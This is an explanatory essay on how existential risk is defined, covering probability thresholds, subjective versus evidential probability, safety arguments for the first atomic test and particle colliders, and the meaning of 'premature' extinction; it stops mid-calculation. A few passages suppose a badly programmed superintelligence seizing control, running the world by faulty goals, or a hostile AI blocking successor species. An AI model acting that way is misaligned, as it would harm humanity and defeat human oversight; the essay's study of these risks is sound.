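# How to define existential risk: the roles of probability, timing and certainty

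## What is an existential risk?

An existential risk is a danger to humanity's whole future. Human extinction is the clearest case, but most definitions also cover outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. The usual candidates include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and AI systems with badly chosen goals. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes all four and gave the term its present meaning. Later writers who define the term mostly revise Bostrom's wording or argue with it.

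### The catastrophe and the chance of it

People use "existential risk" to mean either a disaster or the chance that it happens. The two are rarely confused for ordinary dangers such as floods, where "flood risk" means the likelihood of a flood. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, uses "existential catastrophe" for the event and "existential risk" for the risk of that event.

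Confusing a risk of extinction with extinction itself can change an estimate. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) compared the cost-effectiveness of preventing human extinction from biological causes with that of existing biosecurity work. They assumed that each pandemic starting from a certain kind of research has only "a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". They probably meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand would end in extinction. Taken literally, the sentence means that one in ten thousand would create a further chance of extinction, whose size they do not give. If that further chance were one in a hundred, the probability of extinction per pandemic would be 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million, and the expected benefit of preventing a pandemic would shrink a hundredfold.

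Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) noticed the ambiguity in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of 67 published claims about how likely such disasters are. They reject the literal reading because any global pandemic surely carries at least some risk of extinction, however small. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowledge of pandemics, and the sentence alone does not establish which reading is right.

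### Three definitions

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the feared outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition, which Convergence Analysis says is probably the one readers have met most often, covers risks that threaten either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and permanent loss of that life's potential for "desirable future development". With the word "premature", the definition can exclude an extinction that comes after humanity has made good use of its time.

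The third standard definition comes from Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. This definition is the shortest of the three and the only one that defines the event separately from the risk.

The definitions differ less than their wording suggests. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that "humanity", like the broader-sounding "Earth-originating intelligent life", is not meant to exclude whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*, nor does it exclude other animals or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. Ord also counts as "destruction" cases where a little flourishing remains possible or there is a remote chance of recovery. He deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague.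 Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to say "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, so that readers don't think all of it must be lost. Under either wording, a catastrophe that destroyed a modest part of humanity's potential would not be existential, however much it mattered.

"Potential" is the hardest word to interpret in all three definitions. It roughly means the range of good futures still open to humanity, but people disagree about which futures are good, and no fact about the world settles the disagreement. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, contrasts the transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits, with the anarcho-primitivist, who thinks life would reach its full potential if humanity returned to hunting and gathering. Torres also objects to "permanently", because it strictly excludes a civilisation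 that lies in ruins for a billion years and then recovers. Ord's definition reduces that problem a little by allowing for a remote chance of recovery. Some philosophers would drop potential altogether. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses one alternative, a definition based on the loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

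### More than extinction

*The Precipice* describes extinction as only the most obvious way for humanity to lose its potential. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by which outcome becomes permanent: extinction, in which no humans remain; unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation can never be rebuilt; or unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but is stuck in a form with little or no value.

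Bostrom's older classification divides existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity, a society of people whom technology has greatly enhanced. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over humans, as both a possible bang and a possible shriek. It would cause a bang if someone asked it to solve a mathematical problem and it turned the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. It would cause a shriek if it took over and ran a lasting world according to its faulty goals.

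Existential risk can include futures in which nobody dies early. Ord compares these futures to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child may feel no immediate pain, but the damage to the rest of its life can still be enormous.

Many people, however, use the term more narrowly, to mean only a risk of human extinction. Torres thought in 2015 that this sense was the more common one, and cited the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which referred to a threat to "the existence of our entire species". An advantage of this definition is that it is objective, since anyone can check whether a species has died out. But Torres objects that if humans evolved over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and kinder species, the definition would count this welcome development as an existential risk, because *Homo sapiens* would be extinct.

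Bostrom's definition has the opposite problem. Superintelligent digital minds, copied from the brain of a religious extremist, might wipe out humanity and then flourish across the galaxy. Earth-originating intelligent life would survive with its potential arguably intact, so the definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively proposes defining the endangered group as the present population plus any future population that we care about. This handles both cases, but it puts values back into a definition that was supposed to avoid them. For everyday use, Convergence Analysis more simply advises people who mean extinction to write "extinction risk".

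### Existential and global catastrophic risks

Another related term is "global catastrophic risk", which Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković used loosely for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. This category is much wider than existential risk, because the world can recover from most global disasters.

Estimates for pandemics illustrate the gap between global catastrophe and human extinction. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, a review article on solar flares, super-volcanoes, pandemics and AI, reports an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median estimates for the period before 2100 were 5% for a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people and 0.05% for one that causes human extinction, a hundredfold difference. For engineered pandemics, the article cites 10% and 2%, a fivefold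 difference. These are guesses by people at one conference, and the exact figures are unreliable. But they show that the ratio between the two risks isn't fixed, so a writer who treats the terms as interchangeable may misstate a probability by a little or by a factor of a hundred.

(The same article gives Ord's estimate of "the probability of an existential risk" from a natural pandemic over the next hundred years as 0.01%. It is the pandemic researchers' slip again, though here it is obvious that Ord was estimating the catastrophe.)

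### Where probability comes in

Bostrom reached his definition by sorting risks of every size, from car theft upwards. He describes a risk's magnitude by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each member would suffer) and its probability (the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is). He then builds a grid from scope and intensity alone.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
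|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" here covers both death and irreversible damage that radically reduces a victim's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Severe permanent brain injury is terminal for a person, and so is a life sentence in prison. Applied to the whole species, the term covers permanent stagnation and tyranny as well as extinction. A Nazi-style regime that ruled the world for a decade would be endurable rather than terminal, since humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it hit, but not existential.

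Bostrom's grid has no column for probability, but he says that probability can be superimposed on it and that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and human action can change that probability significantly. A risk's place in the grid therefore depends only on its outcome, and its probability determines how much attention it deserves. An asteroid impact that wiped out humanity belongs in the bottom right-hand corner even though Bostrom rates the chance as very small, and a near-certain recession stays in the left-hand column. Such a definition is outcome-only, meaning that it sets conditions on how bad the outcome is but not on how likely or how near it is.

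Bostrom later added a row to the grid for "transgenerational" harms, which reach all the generations that could come to exist. According to Torres, he did so because ageing kills everyone everywhere and would therefore count as both global and terminal, even though humanity as a population carries on. Torres objects that the new row mixes up space and time. An inherited mutation can begin in one person and affect that person's descendants for ever, so it is personal in space and transgenerational in time. Torres proposes treating the two separately and calling a catastrophe existential when it is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity. This fixes the grid but does not change the role Bostrom gave to probability.

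Other critics think that the corner box of Bostrom's grid is too small. *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls his bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. The objection is understandable, since Bostrom's paper describes the world wars as mere ripples from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. But part of the criticism is mistaken, because the chapter treats his category as if it required extinction, which it does not. Bostrom also says that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, and a person could accept the grid as a way to classify risks while rejecting Bostrom's view of which box matters most.

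### What "risk" means

Like "existential" and "potential", the word "risk" is difficult, because it has several senses. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates the main ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007, last revised 2022), and illustrates most of them with smoking. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not occur, as when lung cancer is called a major risk for smokers. It can be the cause of such an event, as when smoking itself is called a health risk. It can also be a probability, as in the roughly 50% risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life.

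In many technical fields "risk" now means expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. If severity is a count of deaths, then a one in ten thousand chance of an event that kills eight billion people is a risk of 800,000 deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie rely on this kind of reasoning when they argue that extinction from bioweapons may be improbable and still well worth preventing. (Hansson lists a further sense, from decision theory, in which a choice "under risk" is one with known probabilities.)

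The standard definitions of existential risk seem to use "risk" mainly to mean a cause. Bostrom's 2002 definition describes a thing with a possible outcome, and his 2013 definition describes a thing that "threatens" one. Ord also uses "threatens", but he defines an existential risk as a kind of risk and leaves "risk" itself undefined. Neither Bostrom nor Ord keeps to this sense in practice. Bostrom lists nuclear holocaust as an existential risk, which sounds like an event, and then writes of a "very small risk" that an asteroid will wipe humanity out, which can only be a probability. Ord's figure of 0.01% for natural pandemics is also a probability. Bostrom's three dimensions of risk include what is needed to calculate expected harm, though he never multiplies them together.

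Much of this switching is harmless because the different uses share one idea. According to Hirvelä (2024), the common ground in the philosophical literature is that risks are unwanted events with some chance of occurring. Ordinary speakers seem to use the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites linguistic evidence that technical definitions of risk have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical contexts.

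The definitions of existential risk set no minimum probability, so a catastrophe with one chance in ten of happening and one with one chance in a trillion both qualify. They also set no time limit. The word "permanently" describes how long the loss lasts, and an extinction a million years away would be as permanent as one next year. If a risk is something that may or may not happen, it is also unclear whether a catastrophe that is certain to happen is an existential risk.

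## How probable must a catastrophe be to count?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom gives the most permissive answer, that any chance above zero is enough, and his main example is a catastrophe that could never have happened.

### The first atomic bomb test

During the Second World War Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse atomic nuclei in the air. Fusion releases energy, so each patch of burning air could heat the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division.

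The answer was that any such fire would go out, because hot air radiates away more energy than fusion can supply. Three of the project's scientists set out the calculation in a 1946 report, choosing the more dangerous assumption wherever the data were uncertain. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers their analysis fairly definitive, but notes that they allowed a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in some more complicated way and wanted further work.

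Bostrom accepts that the first atomic bomb test could not have ignited the atmosphere. He still calls it the first man-made existential risk, because the knowledge available at the time left some room for doubt. For a risk to exist, he writes, "it suffices that there is some subjective probability of an adverse outcome", even if that outcome is later found to have been impossible.

Bostrom applies the same standard to nuclear war. Nobody knows whether an all-out war between the United States and Russia would exterminate humanity, since the effects on the climate are uncertain and some people might survive the first years. He counts such a war as an existential risk as long as "we can't be sure that it wouldn't" exterminate humanity.

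That is a very low bar. There are few large disasters about which anyone can be sure.

### An unstated threshold?

Bostrom doesn't seem to keep to this standard. A few pages later he leaves several hazards off his list of possible sudden extinctions because they "seem too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster". These include solar flares, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, supervolcanoes, air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility. But nobody could be sure in 2002 that a supervolcano wouldn't cause human extinction, so it should count as an existential risk by the standard he applies to nuclear war. He also writes that, apart from asteroids and comets, there were probably no "significant" existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century.

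One explanation is that Bostrom has a minimum probability in mind but never states it. The other is that every possible catastrophe counts, and he is only choosing which ones are worth discussing in a paper.

The second explanation fits the text much better. In the same paragraph as the excluded hazards, Bostrom considers the possibility that humanity mistakenly decides to commit collective suicide, and calls it "an existential risk albeit one whose probability seems extremely slight". If there were a probability threshold, an extremely slight probability would be a reason to deny that it is an existential risk. The word "significant" also suggests that there are insignificant existential risks. And his list includes disasters caused by physics experiments, although he says current theory seems to make them impossible. He keeps them because physicists keep discovering strange new phenomena,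 and an experiment might be dangerous in a way nobody has thought of.

The phrase "too unlikely to cause" is also ambiguous. Supervolcanoes erupt from time to time, and biodiversity loss, which is also on the excluded list, is already happening. Bostrom presumably doubted that these hazards would kill everyone, not that they would occur.

So Bostrom's definition has no hidden probability threshold. But without one, "existential risk" covers so many remote possibilities that most of the useful information comes from the word "significant". A reader who hears that something is an existential risk in his sense learns how bad it could be, but almost nothing about whether to worry.

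### Whose probability?

The word "subjective" in Bostrom's standard could also mislead people, because it suggests that a risk exists whenever somebody feels worried. "Probability" might mean three things here. Personal belief is how confident a particular person is. Evidential probability is how likely something is given a person's evidence, whether or not that person has drawn the right conclusion from it. Objective chance is how likely something is as a feature of the world, whatever anyone knows.

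Bostrom uses "probability" to mean something close to evidential probability. His 2002 paper refers to "the knowledge and understanding available", and in 2013 he described the relevant probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on current evidence. His example in 2013 was an empty cave. If a traveller cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in.

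| Kind of probability | Atomic bomb test | Empty cave |
|---|---|---|
| Personal belief | A risk for anyone who doubted, none for anyone who felt sure | A risk for a nervous traveller, none for a confident one |
| Evidential probability | A risk, though better calculations made it smaller | A risk until the traveller gets a look inside |
| Objective chance | No risk | No risk |

If risk depended on personal belief, a physicist could remove the danger to the atmosphere by becoming overconfident, and a newspaper could create a danger by frightening its readers. The problem with objective chance is that people often learn it too late to act on it. The traveller outside the cave cannot use the fact that there is no lion without knowing it. Evidential probability explains why it was reasonable to check the calculations before the bomb test and to stop worrying afterwards, although the atmosphere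 was the same throughout.

A story about Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the bomb project, shows how all three can differ. According to Kent, an interview published in 1959 reported Compton as saying that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure, because the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability. In 2000 he asked Bethe through an intermediary, and Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Three in a million may have been Compton's honest opinion, but the evidence apparently supported a much smaller number, and the objective chance was zero.

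Evidential probabilities need not come from statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and points out that the engineers had no large trials to rely on either. When a decision can't wait, people have to work with expert judgements that are imprecise and open to dispute.

Very few evidential probabilities are therefore exactly zero. Even a proof that something is impossible might contain a mistake, and when a catastrophe looks extremely unlikely, the possibility of a mistake in the calculation can matter more than the probability it gives.

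### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that if a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, a reader should not simply adopt that number. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the people who wrote the report can make mistakes.

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given". Then:

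P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the contribution from cases in which the argument is right, and the second is the contribution from cases in which it is wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with a probability of one in a thousand. The calculation is:

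- if the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion;
- if the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the scientists lowered their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, without making a flaw any less likely, the total would hardly change.

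The formula also applies when a report concludes that a catastrophe is impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, but P(X) can still be greater than zero because the second product remains.

To judge whether a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is realistic, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They regard this as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many errors never lead to a retraction, but admit that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones. As evidence of how often people make mistakes in simple arithmetic, they cite hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations even though a patient's life may depend on it.

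An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He was far off because his theory left out radioactive decay, which keeps the planet warm and was unknown at the time. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo is the most worrying example for anyone inclined to trust physicists' safety calculations, since its designers were working in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

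If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then the probability that the whole argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

All three parts have to hold, so the argument is at best as reliable as its weakest part.

Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a calculation should raise the estimate when the calculated probability is tiny, although in general it could just as well lower it. If the calculated probability is one in a billion, there is very little room below it, so almost any other value that might turn out to be right is higher. For the same reason, the correction barely matters for large risks, where it might turn a calculated 10% into 10.001%.

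They also apply the argument to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest number in the example is the second figure of one in a thousand, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, so the catastrophe could be just as unlikely if the argument is flawed, and the total would then stay at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues describe this probability as the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The formula therefore shows that a tiny calculated risk may be too low, but it can't show by how much.

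### Particle accelerators

The standard test case for this reasoning is the particle accelerator, a machine that smashes beams of particles together at close to the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva both caused public alarm. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. A third possibility was that space is not in its lowest energy state, and that a collision would start a collapse into that state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.

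Physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays already cause collisions at least as violent as these throughout the universe, and the Moon and the stars are still there. One influential analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

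The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. But when they corrected for this effect, using additional evidence, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, a far more reassuring limit than the original one. The episode is good evidence that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments, but it is no evidence that those flaws conceal a danger.

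Kent also objects that the calculated risks were not small. The limit of two in a billion per year comes to two in a hundred million over the ten years that RHIC was due to run. With six billion people alive, that allows for an average of 120 deaths. The most cautious of several limits offered by a second group of physicists, one in a hundred thousand, allows for an average of 60,000. In an earlier draft, the second group described a limit of about one in ten thousand as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the phrase after Kent criticised it.

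Kent compared these figures with existing rules on public exposure to radiation. He concluded that consistency with them would require a risk of no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations were given no weight. His figures are limits, not estimates. Evidence that a risk is below two in a hundred million is compatible with zero risk, and the physicists had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

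The estimate for the LHC is even smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster, but that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one) at a conference in Oxford. That figure may be fine as a statement about what the physics implies, but it isn't credible as the overall probability that the machine destroys the Earth, because nobody could be that confident of having made no mistake.

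Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings took a better approach, which was to give several arguments and no number. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes ought at least to keep their electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. And if both arguments failed, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose each argument had a one in a hundred chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent. All three would then fail together only one time in a million. (Real arguments about the same physics are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is too optimistic.)

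Ord and colleagues praised this structure but thought the safety report should not settle the question. They calculated that if there were a one in ten thousand chance that the whole case was flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They saw no argument that established this.

### The case for a threshold

If every safety argument might be flawed, it is hard to call anything safe. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is a good answer for the pencil, but it works less well when somebody describes a way for the catastrophe to happen, however far-fetched, because the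 possibilities are then no longer balanced.

Philosophers call the resulting problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him with some enormous benefit. The man thinks the stranger will almost certainly not keep the promise. But if he decides by multiplying the benefit by its probability, the stranger can always persuade him by promising more. A threat works the same way, and human extinction, which would also prevent all future generations, is about as large a threat as anyone can make. Greaves observes that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value. Some people take this as a reason to work on existential risks, while others suspect that the same reasoning would justify almost anything.

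According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality tells people to choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The theory runs into problems when there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The probabilities halve as the prizes double, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. The theory therefore implies that a player should pay any finite price for a ticket, even though half of players would win only 2 units.

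Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended a similar view. This approach is called Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It is attractive because it lets people refuse the mugger and put a sensible price on the St Petersburg ticket, whose enormous but very improbable prizes they can ignore.

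Monton's rule is about decisions, but someone could build it into the definition of existential risk, so that a possible catastrophe counts only if its probability is above, say, one in a million. The term would then no longer cover collective suicide and killer pencils, and calling something an existential risk would imply that it was worth taking seriously.

One reason to hesitate over that threshold is that it needs precise numbers for the catastrophes where the numbers are least reliable. Under it, an accelerator risk calculated at one in a billion would not count. *Probing the Improbable* corrects for the chance that the calculation is wrong, which raises the same risk to just over one in a million, so it would count. Its status would then depend on a guess about how likely the catastrophe is if the calculation is wrong. The atomic bomb test would be an existential risk on Compton's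 figure of three in a million, but presumably not on Bethe's view.

### How finely to divide the risks

A probability threshold has a more basic problem, even if the probabilities are known exactly. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring improbable possibilities makes a person's decisions depend on how those possibilities are divided up.

Whether a danger meets a probability threshold can depend on how finely it is divided. If the threshold is one in a million and the probability of extinction from an engineered pandemic is one in a hundred thousand, the pandemic counts. But the same danger can also be described as a hundred equally likely dangers, one for each pathogen that somebody might engineer. Each then has a probability of one in ten million, so none of them counts, even though the overall danger is the same.

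The problem gets worse when different people are responsible for different items. Suppose a thousand laboratories each plan an experiment with a one in two million chance of ending the world. Each laboratory can truthfully report that its experiment is below the threshold, but the probability that at least one of them ends the world is about one in two thousand.

A defender of thresholds could insist on comparing only the total probability of existential catastrophe, from all causes, with the threshold. That would stop anyone from hiding a large risk by dividing it into smaller ones, but the threshold would no longer sort individual hazards. If the total was above one in a million, killer pencils would be included in it along with every other hazard.

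Tail discounting is a more careful version of this repair. It ranks all the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, up to a fixed total probability. Because the ranking depends on how good the outcomes are, a hundred ways to go extinct sit together at the bad end however anyone describes them. Cibinel (2023) argues that tail discounting doesn't rescue the approach, because any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate in some cases or leads to circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The same dilemma arises if the threshold varies from one situation to another.

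Beckstead and Thomas explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why every theory is likely to have some implausible implications. Suppose a person can swap a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of a vastly better one. That looks like a good trade. So does swapping that chance for one that is 0.1% smaller, but of something vastly better still. After 20,000 trades that each looked good, the person has exchanged a certain benefit for about a two-in-a-billion chance of an unimaginably large one.

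Accepting the final result is, in their terms, reckless, while refusing one of the trades is timid, because it means giving up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in the risk of getting nothing. The only other option is to say that each step is an improvement but the whole series is not, which means denying that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. A corresponding paradox arises for bad outcomes.

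A probability threshold is a form of timidity. If the line is at one in a million, an extinction risk of 1.01 in a million counts in full, but one of 0.99 in a million doesn't count at all, however many lives are at stake. A policy that lowered the risk from the first figure to the second would seem to have eliminated it, although 98% of it would remain. This doesn't prove thresholds are wrong, because recklessness is hard to accept too. But such an abrupt cutoff is a poor property for a definition, since people want to use a definition to identify what kind of thing they are dealing with before they decide how much to care about it.

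People who approve experiments need a limit on acceptable risk, but they can set one without changing what "existential risk" means. Kent proposes that society agree on acceptable limits well before any hazardous experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it. He doubts that everyone would agree on a single figure and would be content with a range of carefully argued opinions. Such a limit determines which risks are worth taking, but a risk below it is still a risk and must be counted in the total when a thousand laboratories ask for permission at once.

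Whether to set a minimum probability may matter less for AI than for particle accelerators, because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

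## Can a catastrophe that is certain to happen be a risk?

A disaster at a particle accelerator is extremely improbable, but nobody doubts that humanity will die out one day. Greaves calls this inevitable "if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe". Heat death is the state in which energy has spread out so evenly that none of it can do the work that life requires.

Humanity will eventually go extinct, so if every extinction were an existential catastrophe, the risk of one would be 100%. Preventing asteroid strikes or pandemics would not lower that figure, so it would be useless for choosing between policies. Greaves writes that if humanity lasted as long as the laws of thermodynamics allow, its end would not be an existential catastrophe "in any decision-relevant sense".

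The usual solution is to add the word "premature", as Bostrom did in his 2013 definition. Only an extinction that comes too early then counts, so the definition excludes the heat death of the universe, and existential risk is again something that people might reduce.

### Earlier than what?

An extinction can only be too early compared with some other date, and Bostrom's definition does not supply one.

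The date could be the end of a species' natural lifespan, the age that humanity might expect to reach if it faced only the hazards that other mammals face. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of natural hazards causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. A species that faced that risk every year would last 870,000 years on average. Since the estimate is an upper limit, humanity's natural lifespan could be much longer.

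The date could also be the end of the Earth's habitable period. The Sun is growing brighter and, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, will make the planet uninhabitable to animals "within several billion years". Vasco Grilo assumes only one billion in his 2024 commentary on Greaves. Or the date could be the physical limit, the last moment at which life of any kind is possible anywhere, which is much later.

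| Benchmark | Extinction next century | Extinction in five million years | Extinction when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural lifespan of about 870,000 years | Premature | Not premature | Not premature |
| Earth's habitable period | Premature | Premature | Not premature |
| Physical limit | Premature | Premature | Premature |

All three benchmarks lead to the same conclusion about a catastrophe in the next century, which is why most people who work on existential risk can leave the word vague. They lead to different conclusions about the Sun. If a brighter Sun killed the last humans a billion years from now, humanity would have lasted more than a thousand times its natural lifespan and reached the end of the Earth's habitable period. But other stars would still be shining, and humanity could in principle have moved to one of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly points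 out that on such timescales humans may have adapted or spread beyond the Earth. Humanity might therefore survive even though the Sun is certain to make the Earth uninhabitable.

The natural lifespan is the weakest of the three benchmarks because it uses an average as a deadline. With a constant yearly risk of extinction, about 63% of species would die out before reaching the average age, so most ordinary extinctions would count as premature. The benchmark also implies that once humanity had passed its expected age, an engineered plague that killed everyone would no longer be an existential catastrophe. People don't reason that way about individuals, since they still consider it murder to kill a ninety-year-old who has outlived the average person.

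The Earth's habitable period has a similar fault, because it assumes that people never leave. The physical limit avoids both problems, and Greaves's remark about thermodynamics suggests this limit. Taken literally, though, it would make an extinction premature even an hour before the last possible moment, when there would be almost nothing left to lose. The amount of good future an extinction removes seems to be what matters, and the number of years is only a rough guide to that.

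Grilo raises a different doubt about "premature", which is whether human extinction would be the end of intelligent life on Earth at all. Another intelligent species might evolve and take humanity's place. Starting from the 66 million years between the last mass extinction and the present, and doubling that figure to allow for further catastrophes, he assumes that a replacement would take 132 million years on average. With a billion habitable years left, the chance that none appears is then about 0.05%. He concludes that an asteroid like the one that struck 66 million years ago would probably not be an existential catastrophe even if it killed every human. (He makes an exception for a hostile AI, which could prevent any successor from taking over.)

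That conclusion rests on a single observation, and the rest of the fossil record counts against it. If intelligent species arose about every 132 million years, the last 500 million years, which included five mass extinctions, should have produced about four of them. As far as anyone knows, they produced one. Still, Grilo is right that if a definition protects "Earth-originating intelligent life", whether human extinction qualifies depends partly on evolutionary biology.

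### Certain unless somebody acts

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that is certain to hit the Earth in 500 years and kill everyone unless people deflect it. This asteroid would clearly be an existential risk, even though the catastrophe is certain if nobody acts.

The strangeness goes away once the two meanings of "certain" are kept apart. The heat death of the universe will happen whatever anyone does. The asteroid will strike if nobody does anything, which is conditional certainty, and it leaves the actual probability well below 100%. Say there is a 95% chance that people try to deflect the asteroid and a 90% chance that an attempt works. Then:

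P(strike) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

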